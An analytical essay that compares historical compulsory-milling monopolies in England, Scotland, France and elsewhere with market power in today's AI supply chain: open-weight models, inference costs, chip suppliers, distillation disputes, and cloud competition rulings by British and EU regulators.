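Epoch AI, a research group, combined many tests into a single scale and estimated in October 2025 that open models were about three months behind closed ones on average. In 2024 it had found gaps of 5 to 22 months, depending on the test. The two estimates used different methods, so the gap may have shrunk less than the difference between them. Both also predate GPT-6 and Claude Fable. In late 2026 the best open-weight models, which were Chinese, were still some months behind the best closed ones.

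An average can hide a larger gap on difficult tasks. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's models in September 2025. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cybersecurity tasks than the best DeepSeek model. One American model also reached similar overall results for 35% less money, because a low price per token doesn't help much if a model needs more tokens. The American government wants American models to succeed, so it would be useful for someone else to repeat the comparison.

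How much a few months matter depends on the work. A company that uses a model to sort customers' emails may not notice the difference, while a company that uses one to repair complicated software might lose more in staff time than it saves on tokens.

### The cost of running one

DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 gigabytes of fast memory at one byte each. An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes, so a standard server with eight of them can hold the model and the text it is processing. At the late November 2026 rent of $6.88 per chip per hour, that server would cost about $55 an hour, or $480,000 a year. Some later models are bigger. Kimi K2, which the Chinese lab Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has a trillion parameters and would nearly fill the same server.

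The cost per token depends on how busy the server is. Suppose that it can write 10 million tokens an hour:

| Share of capacity in use | Tokens written per hour | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 million | $5.50 |
| 50% | 5 million | $11 |
| 10% | 1 million | $55 |

OpenAI charged $10 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026 and $40 for GPT-6.2 Astra. On these assumptions, a company would have to run its server at more than half of capacity, day and night, to beat Sol's price. At a tenth of capacity, it would pay more than Astra's price for an older and weaker model. Including OpenAI's input charges would make self-hosting look better, though the table also leaves out the cost of staff to look after the server.

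The costs of running an open-weight model on a rented server are almost the reverse of a hand mill's. A hand mill cost its owner nothing while idle, and most of the expense was the labour of turning it. A rented server costs the same whether idle or busy, and each extra token takes almost no labour. Home grinding therefore suited people who needed a little meal now and then, whereas self-hosting suits companies with a large, steady workload or with data they do not want to send to anyone else.

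Small users can still benefit from open models by paying a company that runs them for many customers. This is more like taking grain to an independent mill. The company keeps its machines busy, and if it raises its price, customers can get the same model from another company.

Akimitsu reports that Chinese open-weight models drew about 66% of OpenRouter's traffic in July 2026. That figure mostly measures this second kind of escape, since it leaves out models that companies run on their own machines. It also overstates the open models' share of the whole market, because OpenRouter's users are not typical customers. Their share of spending is probably smaller still. If the Chinese models cost a tenth as much per token as the rest, 66% of the tokens would account for only 16% of spending.

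### Are models becoming a commodity?

Grogan argues that open weights have turned models into a commodity, a product so similar across sellers that buyers choose mainly on price. If so, labs will have trouble earning rent from models.

Grogan points out that most training data comes from the public internet and that the methods that made DeepSeek efficient are in published reports. One of these methods is to use only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters for each token. He also thinks that money buys less of a lead than it used to. GPT-4 cost well over ten times as much to train as GPT-3, but by his figures it scored only about 16 points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, rising from 70% to 86.4%. DeepSeek then matched o1 for a reported training cost of less than $6 million, although Anthropic's chief executive had predicted that leading models would soon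 cost $5 billion to $10 billion.

Much of a model's ability now comes from later stages of training and from letting it reason for longer. Grogan gives the example of GPT-5, which used less computing in its first stage of training than GPT-4.5 did. A lab that can afford the largest first stage therefore has less of an advantage. Grogan expects the profits to move to companies that build applications with interchangeable models.

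Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The $6 million covers the final training run of the model R1 was built on. DeepSeek said it excluded earlier research and experiments, which a lab starting from nothing would also need to pay for. Grogan's exam scores also understate the progress, because 70% was the score of a later model, GPT-3.5. GPT-3 got only about 44%, so GPT-4 made roughly a quarter as many mistakes as GPT-3.

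Company accounts since Grogan wrote in March 2026 do not fit the argument very well either. In the first half of that year, Anthropic still had its 85% margin over the cost of serving customers. Sellers of a true commodity would undercut each other until most of that margin was gone. The November price cuts show some pressure, but customers were still paying $40 per million output tokens for the newest models while much cheaper ones were available.

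It may be more accurate to say that last year's models become a commodity. Several labs can soon do work that only one could do at first, and the price of that work collapses. The leading lab can charge more only for what the others cannot do yet, so its rent depends on staying ahead. A lord did not have this problem, because his mill did not have to grind any better in 1700 than in 1600.

Even if models become a commodity, someone else in the supply chain may still collect rent. Akimitsu cites Widder and colleagues (2024), who argue that talk of "open" models obscures how few companies control the computing and infrastructure behind them. The $55 an hour in the example above goes to the server's owner, and part of the server's price went to Nvidia. If free models lead people to use more AI, demand for chips will rise.

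Another paper that Akimitsu cites, by Sastry and colleagues (2024), explains why compute is easier to control than software. Chips can be detected and counted, and their owners can keep other people from using them. The same was true of millstones, which the abbot's men could find by searching a house and then carry off. Open model weights are almost impossible to confiscate once thousands of people have copied them, but users still need a machine that a supplier can refuse to sell them or a government can stop at the border.

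Grogan partly agrees, since he expects running models to become the main continuing expense of AI. But he thinks Nvidia will face more competition there than it did in training, because buyers will look for the most tokens per dollar. So whether open models can free their users from the chokepoint depends largely on other companies' chips.

### Chips from Google, Amazon and Huawei

Google has designed its own accelerators, called TPUs, for over a decade and trains its Gemini models on them. It also rents them out, and in October 2025 Anthropic announced a deal to use up to a million TPUs. Amazon has two lines of chips, Trainium for training models and Inferentia for running them. Also in October 2025, Amazon said that nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running in a group of data centres for Anthropic.

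A lab large enough to rewrite its software for other chips has real alternatives to Nvidia. Smaller companies have a harder time switching, since most AI software was written for Nvidia's chips. A company that leaves Nvidia for TPUs or Trainium usually rents them from Google or Amazon, which then has some of the power that Nvidia had. Three suppliers are still much better than one, just as Bovey's bakers were better off with mills at Pullabrook and Chudleigh.

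Nvidia, Google and Amazon compete in AI chips but rely on the same suppliers. TSMC makes their advanced chips, and the same three companies supply their high-bandwidth memory. A shortage of either would raise everyone's costs.

China's chipmakers are building a more separate supply chain because American export controls leave them little choice. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 of its Ascend chips. SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that the system did almost twice as much arithmetic as Nvidia's 72-chip equivalent but used about four times the electricity. Each Huawei chip did roughly a third as much arithmetic as each Nvidia chip. The system is perhaps the best modern match for the hand mill, because it does the job with much more effort but nobody abroad can take it away.

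Quantity was also a problem. An American official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. He was defending the export controls, so he had a reason to give a low number. But even twice that number would be fewer chips than Amazon had running for one customer a few months later.

### Copied models and smuggled chips

Some ways around a monopoly broke the supplier's rules or the law. Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs, could let a lab catch up without paying for all the research its competitor did. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling Claude, using about 24,000 accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

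The American labs could close the accounts but could not recall models that people had already downloaded. How much distillation helped the Chinese labs is uncertain. They have also published real technical advances, and their accusers sell competing products, so may not be impartial about where those advances came from. Others see some irony in the complaint. Grogan notes that OpenAI told the British government it would be "impossible" to train modern models without copyrighted material, much of which belonged to people who had not agreed to its use.

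A lab that relied mainly on distillation would probably stay behind, because it would need a better model to learn from. But it could still cost that model's owner a lot of money. If competitors can offer most of a new model's ability within a few months, the owner has only those months to earn back what it spent.

Smugglers get around the controls on chips. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that they brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because there are no public records of the trade. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's chips had reached China in three months.

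If the middle estimate is about right, smuggling brought in more than two thirds as many chips as the American official thought Huawei could make the next year, and most of the smuggled chips were probably better. Enforcement caught only some of the smuggling. In December 2025 American prosecutors said they had broken up a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. They had seized more than $50 million in chips and cash, and a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty.

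These cases suggest that a ban can make chips scarcer and more expensive without keeping them out altogether. The abbots of St Albans also failed to eliminate hand mills completely, although they had a much smaller area to search.

### Who pays for open models?

Developers that give away their models' weights still pay for training, and most of the large ones have another source of income. Alibaba sells cloud computing, Meta sells advertising, and DeepSeek belongs to the founder of a hedge fund. Nvidia releases open models too, and it gains whenever people need more chips to run them.

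Giving a model away can be profitable if it helps to sell something else. Suppose a cloud company spends $200 million on an open model that brings it $1 billion of extra sales, at a margin of 30%. It earns $300 million from those sales, $100 million more than it spent. But other cloud companies can run the same model without having paid to develop it. If they take half of the extra sales, the first company earns only $150 million, $50 million less than it spent.

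Smaller labs such as Moonshot AI and MiniMax are in a harder position because they sell access to the same models they give away. Releasing models openly makes them better known and attracts developers, but they depend on investors who presumably want a return eventually. Such a lab may decide to keep its best model closed once it has enough customers. Even Meta, which can afford to give models away, has become more cautious. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in July 2025 that it would have to be careful about what it released.

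Governments might also fund open models. Grogan argues that a government has more control if it holds a model's weights than if it is a customer, because it can keep using the model regardless of the developer's policies or finances. That would be a reason to fund open models even if they never made a profit. But a government that pays for a model might want to keep it from other countries.

Nobody can recall the open-weight models already released, but they will not hold down prices for long if new ones stop coming. In the earlier example, an API seller could charge up to $3.50 per million tokens, including $2 because its model was better than the open alternative. If open models did not improve and closed ones did, until that advantage was worth $4, the seller could charge $5.50.

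## How compulsory milling ended

English households used hand mills and rival millers for centuries, but this did not end suit of mill, the duty to grind at the lord's mill. The duty ended at different times in different regions. Winter cites the historian John Orbell, who found that it had disappeared from the south and east by 1780 and from the Midlands by 1800, but lasted longer in the West Country and the north. The Mills Archive's *Post-medieval mills and milling, 1540-1750* adds that it had already lost much of its force in the south and east by 1750. At Wakefield in Yorkshire, it survived into the 1850s.

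### Fewer customers after the Black Death

The Black Death killed somewhere between a third and a half of England's people in 1348–9, and later outbreaks kept the population low. Mills had less grain to grind, while a shortage of workers made repairs more expensive. A lord's income from his mill could therefore fall much further than the population did, as in this invented case:

| | Before the plague | After the plague |
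|---|---|---|
| Grain ground in a year | 3,200 bushels | 1,920 bushels |
| Toll at a sixteenth | 200 bushels | 120 bushels |
| Value of the toll at 6d a bushel | £5 | £3 |
| Repairs and wages | £2 | £2 10s |
| **Left for the lord** | **£3** | **10s** |

The mill loses 40% of its grain and the lord loses more than 80% of his income. Corn stayed fairly expensive until the 1370s, which protected lords because their toll came in grain. After that, mill rents fell on many estates and lords abandoned some of their mills.

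Mills in towns may have done better. The Victoria County History records that the Duke of Lancaster's one mill at Leicester was worth £5 in 1361. A second was built in 1377–8 for £6 10s 9½d, and by 1399 the mills were worth £8 a year. If there were still two, that was £4 each, a fifth less than in 1361. The drop from the level before the plague may have been larger, since 1361 was twelve years after the first outbreak. But at £4 a year, a new mill would still have recovered its building cost in under two years, ignoring repairs.

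The plague also left lords with empty holdings, and tenants who disliked one manor could look for land on another. Suppose a household's toll was worth 15d a year and its land brought in 10s of rent. Letting the household grind elsewhere lost the lord 15d, but if his fines drove the tenant away, he lost both toll and rent, a total of 11s 3d, or nine times as much, so he had good reason to overlook a hand mill.

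Richard Holt and John Langdon both found that manor courts heard fewer milling cases after the plague. The deaths explain some of that decline, because a village with 40% fewer people would probably have had about 40% fewer offenders. The rest may have occurred because lords stopped enforcing the duty or because tenants obeyed it.

The right survived, and lords enforced it again when conditions changed. By the late sixteenth century the population had recovered and land was scarce, so tenants could no longer gain much by threatening to leave. Rising corn prices had also made the toll more valuable. In 1607 the surveyor John Norden noted that a manorial mill could bring in significant profits.

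People who were used to choosing their own mill objected. At Bovey Tracey in 1601 they told the Exchequer that nobody had enforced the duty "untill now of late" and that their lord, a "greedy and covetous mynded man", had invented it. The court upheld the lord's decree, although a long lapse should have been a good defence against a right based on custom. The revival was less complete in the parish of Halifax, where, according to the Mills Archive, people built several mills between 1558 and 1640 to compete with the lord's. The courts suppressed some of them, but others survived.

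### Ready-ground meal

Suit of mill depended on people having grain to grind, so a household that bought meal had nothing to take to the mill. The law long discouraged such sales, because regrating (buying food to resell at a profit) had been an offence since the fourteenth century. In 1608 the lord of Bovey Tracey accused his rival John Skirdon of regrating, saying he had bought wheat, rye and barley, ground them and sold the meal to the inhabitants.

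Later in the century Henry Clapp, who ran the lord's own mills, did the same thing openly. He claimed to buy 20 or 30 bushels of wheat a week, grind them and sell the meal to "the poore people and inhabitants". If the town still used about 160 bushels a week, as witnesses had estimated around 1600, Clapp was supplying between an eighth and a fifth of it. This did the lord no harm as long as Clapp ground the wheat at the lord's mills, but other millers could sell meal too. By the 1720s mills outside the manor were supplying Bovey's market, and William Leaker, a farmer of about 80, said he had been buying meal there for twenty years.

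Even people who grew their own grain could avoid the lord's mill by selling the grain and buying meal. Suppose a farmer could sell a bushel for 5s and buy the meal from a bushel for 5s 3d. The exchange would cost him 3d, while a toll of a sixteenth would cost him 3¾d. Once such a trade was legal, the lord could not charge much more than the dealers' margin without losing customers, whatever the decrees required of people who still brought grain to a mill.

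Christopher Bale, the lord who sued in 1722, therefore needed the court both to confirm that people had to grind at his mills and to keep other mills' meal out of the manor. In 1732 the court declared that suit of mill was "Established" and that people should observe it, but it found the ban on outside meal void.

Bale had won the older and grander of his two claims, but the one he lost mattered more. Winter found no Exchequer suit over the mills after 1732. People were still using them in 1738, when a dispute over the toll dish, the miller's measure, came before the county magistrates. The mills kept working until they burned down in 1925.

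The timing makes the sale of meal a good explanation for the end of the lawsuits at Bovey Tracey, but it was probably not the only cause. Mill cases in the Exchequer had been declining across the country since the 1630s, so a later lord might have stopped suing anyway. Winter thinks that many other communities changed in a similar way, as farm workers received less of their pay in grain and millers began to buy wheat wholesale and sell flour. That would fit the regional dates, since large urban markets developed early in the south-east. It would also explain why the duty disappeared there so quietly, since the duty could lapse as customers started buying flour, without the lord giding it up on a particular date.

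### Buying out the lord in Leeds and Wakefield

In the industrial north the right was still worth a lot of money in the nineteenth century. Winter notes that the tenants of certain northern manors paid more than £10,000 to end it. Leeds was one of the places that bought its release. Connell (1975), in *Industrial Development in South Leeds, 1790–1914*, explains that everyone in the old manor had to grind at the King's Mills on Swinegate, except the occupants of properties that had once belonged to a manor of the Knights Templar, a medieval military order.

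In the age of steam, the boundaries of medieval manors still affected where people could build mills. South of the river, Holbeck had belonged to a priory in York and Hunslet to the manor of Beeston, so neither owed its grain to the King's Mills. Connell lists four steam-powered corn mills that opened there between about 1823 and 1831, including one of 12 horsepower and one of 30. A steam mill needed coal, which was cheap in Leeds, but did not need one of the few good river sites. The monopoly had therefore become more of a nuisance to the town, because it now kept out mills that could have stood almost anywhere.

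The Corporation of Leeds bought the King's Mills for £13,000 under a private Act of Parliament. The Act was to free the inhabitants from having to grind their "corn, grain, and malt" at the mills and to compensate the owner. Its promoters planned to raise the money through a charge on land and buildings in the manor, or by other means set out in the Act. Connell dates the purchase to 1838, but the Act probably passed in 1839, because in a notice in The Gazette dated 7 November 1838 the promoters announced only that they would apply to Parliament in its next session.

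A compulsory charge solved a problem that the people of Bovey Tracey had faced when they set up their common fund. Each household would have preferred to let its neighbours pay, because everybody in the manor would be free once somebody had paid the owner. The charge also changed who bore the burden. Under the toll, a poor family that ate a lot of bread had paid heavily, while the owner of a large warehouse might have paid nothing. Under the charge, the warehouse owner paid more, unless he could recover it from his tenants in higher rent.

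The £13,000 was a modest sum for Leeds, which had roughly 80,000 inhabitants. It came to a little over 3 shillings each, or, at 5% interest, the equivalent of £650 a year for ever for the whole town. The price also covered the mills, and a site with water power in the middle of a growing town would have been valuable even without captive customers, so the monopoly alone must have cost less.

Wakefield took longer to end its monopoly. White (1858), in *Directory of Leeds, Halifax, Huddersfield, Wakefield*, reports that the inhabitants had bought the milling right about three years earlier, "after many attempts to abolish this monopoly". The monopoly had covered Wakefield, Sandal Magna and Crigglestone, with one mill in the town and another at Newmillerdam. An 1868 gazetteer entry on GENUKI's *Wakefield* page mentions large corn mills owned by the corporation. If these included the old compulsory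 mill, the town had stayed in the milling business after ending the monopoly.

The town's markets, which also belonged to the lord of the manor, went to a private company instead. An Act of 1847 let the company buy the lord's market rights and clear houses for a new market place. The company was to raise £12,000 in £10 shares and could borrow another £4,000. By 1853 it had spent £20,000 and was asking Parliament for permission to double both its share capital and its borrowing. Its shareholders presumably expected to get their money back from the people who used the market, so the purchase transferred the right without freeing anybody from it.

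### Abolition by law

Scotland let people end compulsory milling one mill at a time by paying the mill's owner. Under the Thirlage Act of 1799, landholders or mill owners could have the duty converted into a fixed yearly payment. Townspeople who had to use a particular mill for the grain they brought into the town could ask the sheriff, the local judge, to summon a jury to value the mill owner's right. Once they had paid the owner that sum, they were permanently released from the duty.

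Converting the duty did not necessarily save anyone money. Suppose a farmer ground 100 bushels a year at a mill that took a sixteenth of the grain from bound customers and a twenty-fourth from everyone else. He gave up 6¼ bushels, about two more than a free customer. If the jury set his yearly payment at those two bushels, he would pay them to the old mill and about four more to whichever miller he chose, and would be no better off. He gained only if the new miller was cheaper or did better work. But the old mill now had to compete for his grain, and many Scottish mills went out of use in the following decades.

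Some remnants of thirlage survived until 28 November 2004, when an Act passed by the Scottish Parliament in 2000 took effect and abolished them. This was 205 years after the first Act on thirlage.

France moved faster. On the night of 4 August 1789, with peasants attacking manor houses across the country, members of the National Assembly competed to give up their privileges, including the mill monopoly. The decrees passed over the next week went less far. They abolished without compensation the dues that came from serfdom, but people had to keep paying the others until they had bought them out.

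The Assembly worked out the details in March 1790, ending most of the banalités outright. A lord could keep his monopoly for the time being if he could prove that it came from a contract in which the community had received something in return. Buying out a due attached to land cost as much as thirty times the yearly payment. At that rate, a due of 10 livres a year would have cost 300 livres to buy out, and a peasant who borrowed that sum at 5% would have paid 15 livres a year in interest, more than the due itself. Most people refused to pay either the dues or the buyout price. In July 1793 the revolutionary government cancelled what was left without compensation.

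Prussia abolished its version, the *Mühlenzwang*, by an edict of October 1810, while reorganising its economy after losing a war to Napoleon. In some territories it acquired later, the monopoly lasted until a trade code of 1845. In Quebec, where French settlers had introduced the mill monopoly, an Act of 1854 ended it along with the rest of the seigneurial system, and the government compensated the lords for it out of public funds.

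| Place | What ended the monopoly | How long it took | Who bore most of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bovey Tracey | Sales of ready-ground meal | About 25 years of sales before the decree of 1732 | The lord, in lost business |
| Leeds | A purchase under a private Act | Probably about a year from the public notice | Property owners in the manor |
| Scotland | The Act of 1799, then formal abolition | 205 years | People bound to the mills |
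| France | Revolutionary laws | Four years | The lords |
| Quebec | The Act of 1854 | One Act, with valuations afterwards | The public |

The last column shows who paid first, though some of them could pass the cost on. A French farm that no longer owed a toll was worth more to a tenant, so its owner could ask for a higher rent when the lease came up for renewal. French landowners raised rents this way after the Revolution abolished the tithe, a tax in kind that had supported the Church.

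### Did evasion bring it down?

Bennett and Elton, in *History of corn milling, volume 4 Some Feudal Mills*, give a simpler account in which popular hostility gradually ended the monopoly throughout the country.

Hostility and evasion cannot by themselves explain why the monopoly ended when it did, because they continued the whole time it was in force. The people of St Albans were fighting for their hand mills in 1274, and the duty survived in parts of England for nearly six centuries after that. The people of Bovey Tracey resisted for more than 130 years, during which their lords won four decrees.

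The regional pattern also suggests, though less firmly, that hostility was not decisive in ending the duty. The duty disappeared early in the south and east, apparently with little fuss, and lasted longest in places such as Yorkshire, where towns had tried repeatedly to end it. But people had more reason to resist where lords still enforced the duty, so the resistance there may have been a result of its survival.

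Evasion did limit what a lord could charge and made him spend money on lawyers, which must have lowered the price at which he or his successors would sell. Bennett and Elton themselves, quoted by Winter, observed that owners who still held the right in theory had long found it "impracticable and undesirable to enforce". France is the best case for their view, because mass refusal to pay helped to turn a slow and expensive redemption into outright abolition. French peasants too had resented these dues for centuries, but in 1789 the state that had enforced them was falling apart, and by 1793 its new rulers needed the peasants' support.

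### Which of these could happen to AI?

Bargaining power could shift to buyers if companies build more data centres than their customers need. Owners of idle accelerators would then cut their prices, as lords with idle mills and empty land had to make concessions. A start-up renting chips by the hour would benefit much sooner than Anthropic, which has purchase and lease obligations stretching to 2045 and would have to keep paying for capacity it had already ordered, even if the same chips could be rented for less.

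This kind of relief can also be temporary. Lords recovered their position when the population grew, and chip suppliers could recover theirs when demand caught up with supply. The suppliers would recover faster, because accelerators wear out or go out of date within a few years, so a glut could disappear soon after companies stopped ordering new ones. But a supplier that had lost its customers to a competitor would have to win them back with a better or cheaper chip, whereas a lord could revive an old duty in court after decades of neglect.

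Selling finished work closely resembles selling ready-ground meal. A law firm that buys access to a model has to choose the model itself, and to switch it must test another and perhaps rewrite software. If it buys checked contracts at a fixed price each, the seller chooses the model, just as the dealer in Bovey market chose the mill. A seller that handles thousands of contracts a day can afford to compare models constantly and switch for a small saving. The lab that made the model would then find it harder to profit from customers' switching costs.

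This route threatens the labs' rents more than Nvidia's. Bovey's dealers could avoid the lord's mill because there were independent mills a few miles away. A seller of finished contracts who changes labs, however, will usually still depend on the same few chip suppliers. Smaller models that run on a phone or laptop would do more to reduce demand for data-centre chips.

Abolition is harder to apply to AI, because AI customers are under no legal duty that a parliament could repeal. A court or parliament could still remove some restrictions around the product, for example by voiding the labs' contract terms against distillation. The decree of 1732 similarly struck down the ban on outside meal but left the lord's main right in place. Voiding the labs' terms might be unwise, though, because a lab that expected competitors to copy its models might spend less on making them.

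Purchase looks the least promising option. Nvidia would cost about $6.2 trillion at 20 times its yearly operating profit, the multiple implied by a 5% return, based on its profit for autumn 2026. Users or taxpayers would pay twenty years of rent in advance. Leeds knew what it was getting, because the duty to use the King's Mills would otherwise have lasted for ever and no other lord could claim it afterwards. Nvidia's lead depends on each new generation of chips, so a government that bought the company could find a few years later that another designer had overtaken it and was charging just as much.

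Short product lives also make it easier to wait. A household at Bovey Tracey could expect to pay the toll for life, whereas AI customers who can make do with an older model soon pay much less. Accelerators change more slowly than models, but buyers still choose again every few years, and competitors can win the order each time. Nvidia has an advantage with existing customers because their software already runs on its chips.

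## What competition authorities have found and ordered

When mill disputes reached the Court of Exchequer, the judges asked whether the lord's right was genuine, and if it was, they enforced it against his customers. A modern competition authority asks whether customers have a real choice of supplier, and in some cases it can make a company change its terms. Several authorities have looked at parts of the AI supply chain:

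| Authority | Subject | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) | Cloud services | Found harm to competition; Amazon and Microsoft are taking voluntary steps |
| CMA | Microsoft's business software | Has proposed bringing it under special rules |
| European Commission | Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds | Has placed both under binding rules |
| US Federal Trade Commission | Cloud companies' deals with AI labs | Published a study but ordered nothing |
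| US Justice Department | Nvidia, including its purchase of Hugging Face | Had announced no challenge by late October |

### What investigators can see

A competition authority can require companies to hand over contracts, internal documents and records of customers who left. It can therefore find out what large customers pay after discounts and what a company earns on its cloud business alone. Outsiders have to estimate rent from price lists and published accounts.

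The public sees only part of the evidence. In the CMA's *Appendix N Egress fees free switching programmes*, several sentences break off where the authority has removed what Amazon, IBM or Oracle told it. Market shares appear as ranges, such as 30 to 40%. Readers have to trust the CMA's judgement on what is withheld, although a company that disagrees can challenge it in court.

Investigators also have to decide how much weight to give different customers' views. The CMA's *Appendix O Customer views on egress fees* explains that the CMA might give more weight to customers who had considered switching, because they knew more about what it involved. That is sensible, but those customers may not be typical. A company that has never considered switching may be satisfied with its provider, or it may have assumed that switching was hopeless.

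### High returns and little switching

The CMA published its decision on cloud services on 31 July 2025. British customers spent £10.5 billion on these services in 2024, and their spending had grown by nearly 30% a year since 2020. According to the CMA's *Summary of final decision* (2025), Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft each had 30 to 40% of the market for basic computing, storage and networking. Google, in third place, had 5 to 10%.

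The CMA found that both leaders had earned returns "substantially above their cost of capital" for several years. The cost of capital is an ordinary return, so this is close to an official finding of economic rent. The CMA attributed the high returns to concentration and to the difficulty of entering the market, where newcomers must spend heavily on data centres they cannot easily resell.

The finding is weaker evidence about AI because it covers the whole cloud business, including websites and databases. The CMA found that only a small number of customers, mostly model developers, were renting accelerators, and that AI had not yet materially changed competition between cloud companies. It expected AI to matter more later.

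The decision also contains a figure of about £500 million a year, which is easy to mistake for an estimate of overcharging. The CMA was illustrating what customers would lose if prices were 5% above the level in a well-functioning market:

£10.5 billion − (£10.5 billion ÷ 1.05) = £0.5 billion

It did not find that prices were 5% too high. Some cloud prices had risen in recent years and others had fallen.

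Fewer than 1% of customers changed provider each year. This could partly reflect satisfaction, as many customers told the CMA that they valued the quality and innovation they were getting. In a growing market, providers can also compete for new work even if existing work stays where it is. With 30% growth, spending in 2024 was about £2.4 billion higher than the year before. But the CMA looked at where new customers and revenue were going and concluded that the two leaders would probably keep their positions.

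### How a cloud provider holds a customer

A customer that wants to leave its provider may have to pay an egress fee to move its data out. Its software may depend on the provider's proprietary interfaces, the commands through which programs use that company's databases, security and other services. The customer may also be bound by a committed-spend agreement, in which it promised to spend a minimum amount in return for a discount.

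Suppose a company pays £1 million a year for its cloud services, and a rival offers the same services for £900,000. The company has 1,000 terabytes of data:

| Cost of moving everything | Amount |
|---|---|
| Exit fee, at 5p per gigabyte | £50,000 |
| Rewriting and testing software | £300,000 |
| **Total** | **£350,000** |
| Time to recover it from the £100,000 yearly saving | 3.5 years |

Abolishing the exit fee would only shorten this to three years. The fee matters more to a company with a large archive and simple software. The CMA found that it most affected smaller customers and those with a lot of stored data. It also affects companies that use two clouds at once, because they pay every time data moves between them.

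The company might prefer to move a quarter of its work first. Suppose it has promised to spend at least £900,000 a year with its old provider. The rival would do that quarter for £225,000, but the company would still owe the full £900,000, so its yearly bill would rise from £1 million to £1.125 million. If it had promised only £700,000, its bill would fall to £975,000.

Despite this effect, the CMA decided that committed-spend agreements were not harming competition in their current form, because other providers could profitably match or beat them. It reached a similar conclusion about the free computing that large providers give to start-ups, but warned that this could become harmful if the amounts grew. The CMA evidently did not condemn every practice that critics complained about, which makes the rest of its decision more credible.

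Proprietary interfaces are harder to judge because they often come with useful features. For example, a database that works only on one company's cloud may be faster than a standard one. Companies that use another provider also need staff who know its system, and data takes longer to travel between clouds than within one.

AI may reduce this lock-in. The CMA expects AI coding tools to cut some of the work of moving between clouds. If they halved the example company's rewriting costs and it paid no exit fee, it would recover the cost of moving in a year and a half.

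### Microsoft's software on rival clouds

The CMA's most specific complaint concerned only Microsoft. Many companies depend on Microsoft's Windows Server, SQL Server database and office programs, and want to run them in the cloud. They can use Microsoft's cloud, Azure, or a rival that pays Microsoft for the software. The CMA found that for some products Microsoft charged Amazon and Google more than it charged some of its own cloud customers.

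If an Azure customer pays £100 a month for computing and £50 for software, and Microsoft charges Amazon £70 for the same software, Amazon would have to sell its computing for £80 to match the £150 total. A rival might run data centres for 15% less and still lose the customer.

Some products were not available to Amazon and Google, and customers usually could not transfer existing licences to those companies' clouds. The CMA also found that customers used certain Microsoft products far more on Azure than on the other two clouds. It thought Amazon's and Google's profit margins on services that included Microsoft's software were consistent with partial foreclosure, but accepted that the margins were not conclusive.

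Amazon has market power but is also harmed by Microsoft's. Scottish judges similarly stopped Colonel Skene from extending his power from the mill to the kiln.

Both companies rejected the CMA's conclusions. Microsoft replied in 2025 that the cloud market had never been so dynamic and competitive, and Amazon called the proposed action unwarranted. But a growing market can still yield high returns, and Microsoft did not explain in its reply why its rivals should pay more for its software than its own customers did.

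### Voluntary steps in Britain

The inquiry panel recommended that the CMA's board consider giving Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status" in cloud services, which would let the CMA write binding rules for each company. The board chose a less strict approach in March 2026. The board's chair, Doug Gurr, who used to run Amazon's British business, took no part in the decision.

The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) lists what the companies offered instead. Both agreed to waive exit fees for British customers who were switching and to give them 180 days to finish, up from 90 at Amazon and 60 at Microsoft. A customer could qualify by moving a single service, without closing its account. For customers who use several clouds at once, the companies would charge no more than the cost of moving the data. They also promised direct connections between their data centres and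 those of rivals.

Tech Policy Press' *UK cloud regulator opts for voluntary commitments launches Microsoft investigation* says these commitments are not binding. The companies did agree to write their exit-fee terms into British customers' contracts, so customers should be able to enforce them. But the CMA cannot fine a company for breaking a voluntary commitment as it could for breaking a formal rule.

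Stanciuc's *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (2026) reports that six months later, the companies had dropped their switching fees and begun connecting their data centres to rivals'. The CMA still wanted them to make it easier to manage users' logins across clouds and to move whole systems. It plans another review in spring 2027. Reuters' *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers* (2026) adds that a full investigation remains possible.

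The effect on customers is still unknown. If the switching rate rose well above 1%, that would show that exit fees had been a serious obstacle. Some customers might also get a better price from their existing provider by threatening to leave. The CMA has asked both companies for data on how many customers use the new terms, but it would need data on discounts to detect those savings.

The voluntary steps did not address Microsoft's software prices. The CMA therefore opened a separate investigation into Microsoft's business software in May 2026, and in October it proposed giving the company strategic market status in that area (*Proposed decision*, 2026). It has until 13 February 2027 to make a final decision. If it grants that status, it first wants to examine what Microsoft charges rival clouds and whether customers can freely choose AI assistants other than Microsoft's Copilot. Microsoft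 disputes the CMA's view and says its products, including Copilot, are open and work with other companies' products.

### From investigation to designation in Europe

The European Union has a law for companies that stand between many businesses and their customers, the Digital Markets Act. It calls these companies gatekeepers. A company normally qualifies through its size and its number of users. Kirkwood (2026), in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*, sets out the main tests:

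| Test | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Size | Yearly turnover of €7.5 billion for three years, or an average market value of €75 billion in the last year |
| Reach in the EU | 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users |
| Durability | Meeting the thresholds for three years |

AWS and Azure did not meet these tests, even though their owners are among the largest companies in the world. Cloud companies sell mostly through contracts with businesses, so their users are hard to count. A hospital, for example, may have one contract but thousands of staff and a million patients.

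The Act also lets the Commission investigate a service that falls below the thresholds. It can then consider switching costs, lock-in and whether the company controls several connected services. The Commission opened investigations into AWS and Azure on 18 November 2025 and gave Amazon and Microsoft its preliminary view on 25 June 2026. It designated both services on 8 December, making them the first cloud services under the Act.

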